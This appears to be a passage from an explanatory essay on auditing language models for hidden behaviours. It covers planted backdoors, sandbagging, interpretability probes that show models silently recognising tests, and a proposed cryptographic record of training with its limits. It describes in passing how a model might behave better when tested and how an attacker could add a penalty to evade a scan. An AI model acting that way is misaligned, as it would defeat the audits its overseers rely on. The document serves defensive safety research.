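The auditing games and scans show that behaviours added by ordinary fine-tuning often leave traces that auditors can use. None of them included a cryptographic backdoor, so they don't test whether someone could hide one in a language model. The auditors' failures also had more ordinary causes, such as distracting behaviours, poor use of tools and lack of time.

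Results on planted faults are hard to extrapolate to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internal representations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually. Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberately training in a fault can also make it harder to find. A model that decides to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, while a model trained directly to underperform has no need to reason about it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits of interpretability tools in these games carry over to naturally occurring behaviours.

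Even if a method detects 88% of planted backdoors, its detection rate for a new kind of fault is unknown, so an auditor who finds nothing can't calculate the chance that the model is safe. A developer can reasonably use such a method to screen for common attacks, but not to certify that a model has no hidden behaviour.

### Interpretability as one safeguard among several

Some interpretability researchers accept this limit. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or anything else. He still considers the field worth investing in as one of several layers of defence, but warns against treating it as the only route to detecting deception just because behavioural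 tests are flawed.

Nanda's team has accordingly moved away from trying to reverse engineer models completely and towards methods that researchers can test on practical tasks with today's models, as Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Simple methods may be enough for some of these tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called probes a "really boring technique" that works.

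Anthropic used its tool for describing activations this way in 2026, when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers followed this clue and confirmed it by finding faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

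The tool also suggested that Claude often recognised tests without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure fell when they made the tests more realistic. They advise using it for comparisons, not as an exact rate.

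Audits based on queries can mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Reading its activations can reveal that it has recognised the test, even if this can't show how it would otherwise have behaved.

Combining imperfect methods works best when they fail for different reasons. Two methods that each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% if their failures are independent, but 30% if they miss the same faults. No combination of efficient tests on the finished model would help against an undetectable backdoor. An additional method would help only if it used other information, such as the inputs the model receives in use or how the developer trained it.

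### Certifying the training process

One proposal is to certify how a developer produced the weights instead of trying to establish what they do. Such a scheme could work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, the code, the starting weights and the source of random numbers. Changing any of them later would change the fingerprint.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and publishes their fingerprints.
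3. Afterwards, the auditor picks some stretches of training, reruns them from one saved set of weights and checks that they lead to the next.
4. The auditor checks that the final fingerprint matches the model in use.

If every stretch checks out, the record establishes that the stated procedure and data produced this model, so the developer couldn't have deleted poisoned examples afterwards or edited the weights by hand. The record would also expose an attacker who added a penalty to the training code to evade a scan, as in Khilar's experiment, and would provide the information that ARC's "train and explain" approach needs.

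Rerunning all of training would take about as much computation as the original run. Checking a random sample takes less but is less reliable. Suppose the auditor divides training into 10,000 stretches and reruns 300 chosen at random, which takes 3% of the original computation. The auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one instance of cheating if the developer cheated in 100 stretches, but only a 3% chance if the developer cheated in one.

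Tampering with one stretch of training could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues taught a model such a behaviour with 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary. At 1,000 words each, those conversations would total six million words, while one stretch of a ten-trillion-word training run would cover a billion. The auditor could always rerun the last few stretches, where tampering is most likely to have a lasting effect, but would still be guessing where the developer cheated.

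Saving a model of 70 billion parameters 10,000 times, at two bytes per parameter, also takes 1.4 million gigabytes of storage. Large training runs are hard to repeat exactly, because parallel processors can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest developer might hide changes among them. The auditor also needs access to confidential data and code. A cryptographic proof could in principle show that the computation was correct without revealing the data, but producing it takes far more computation than the training itself.

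A training record also has to cover the random numbers, because the dishonest trainers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe tamper only with those. To prevent this, the developer could commit to one random number before the auditor supplies another, and the training code could combine the two so that neither side controls the result. This would also stop a developer from planting the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, so a training record could rule out a backdoor that even an auditor with unlimited computing time can't reliably detect from the weights.

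But a genuine record doesn't show that the data are harmless. Someone still has to find the poisoned examples, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents did worse when they had more data to search. If the developer started from another organisation's model, the record also doesn't cover how that organisation trained it. If honest training on ordinary data produces a deceptive model, the record will correctly show that the developer followed the stated procedure.
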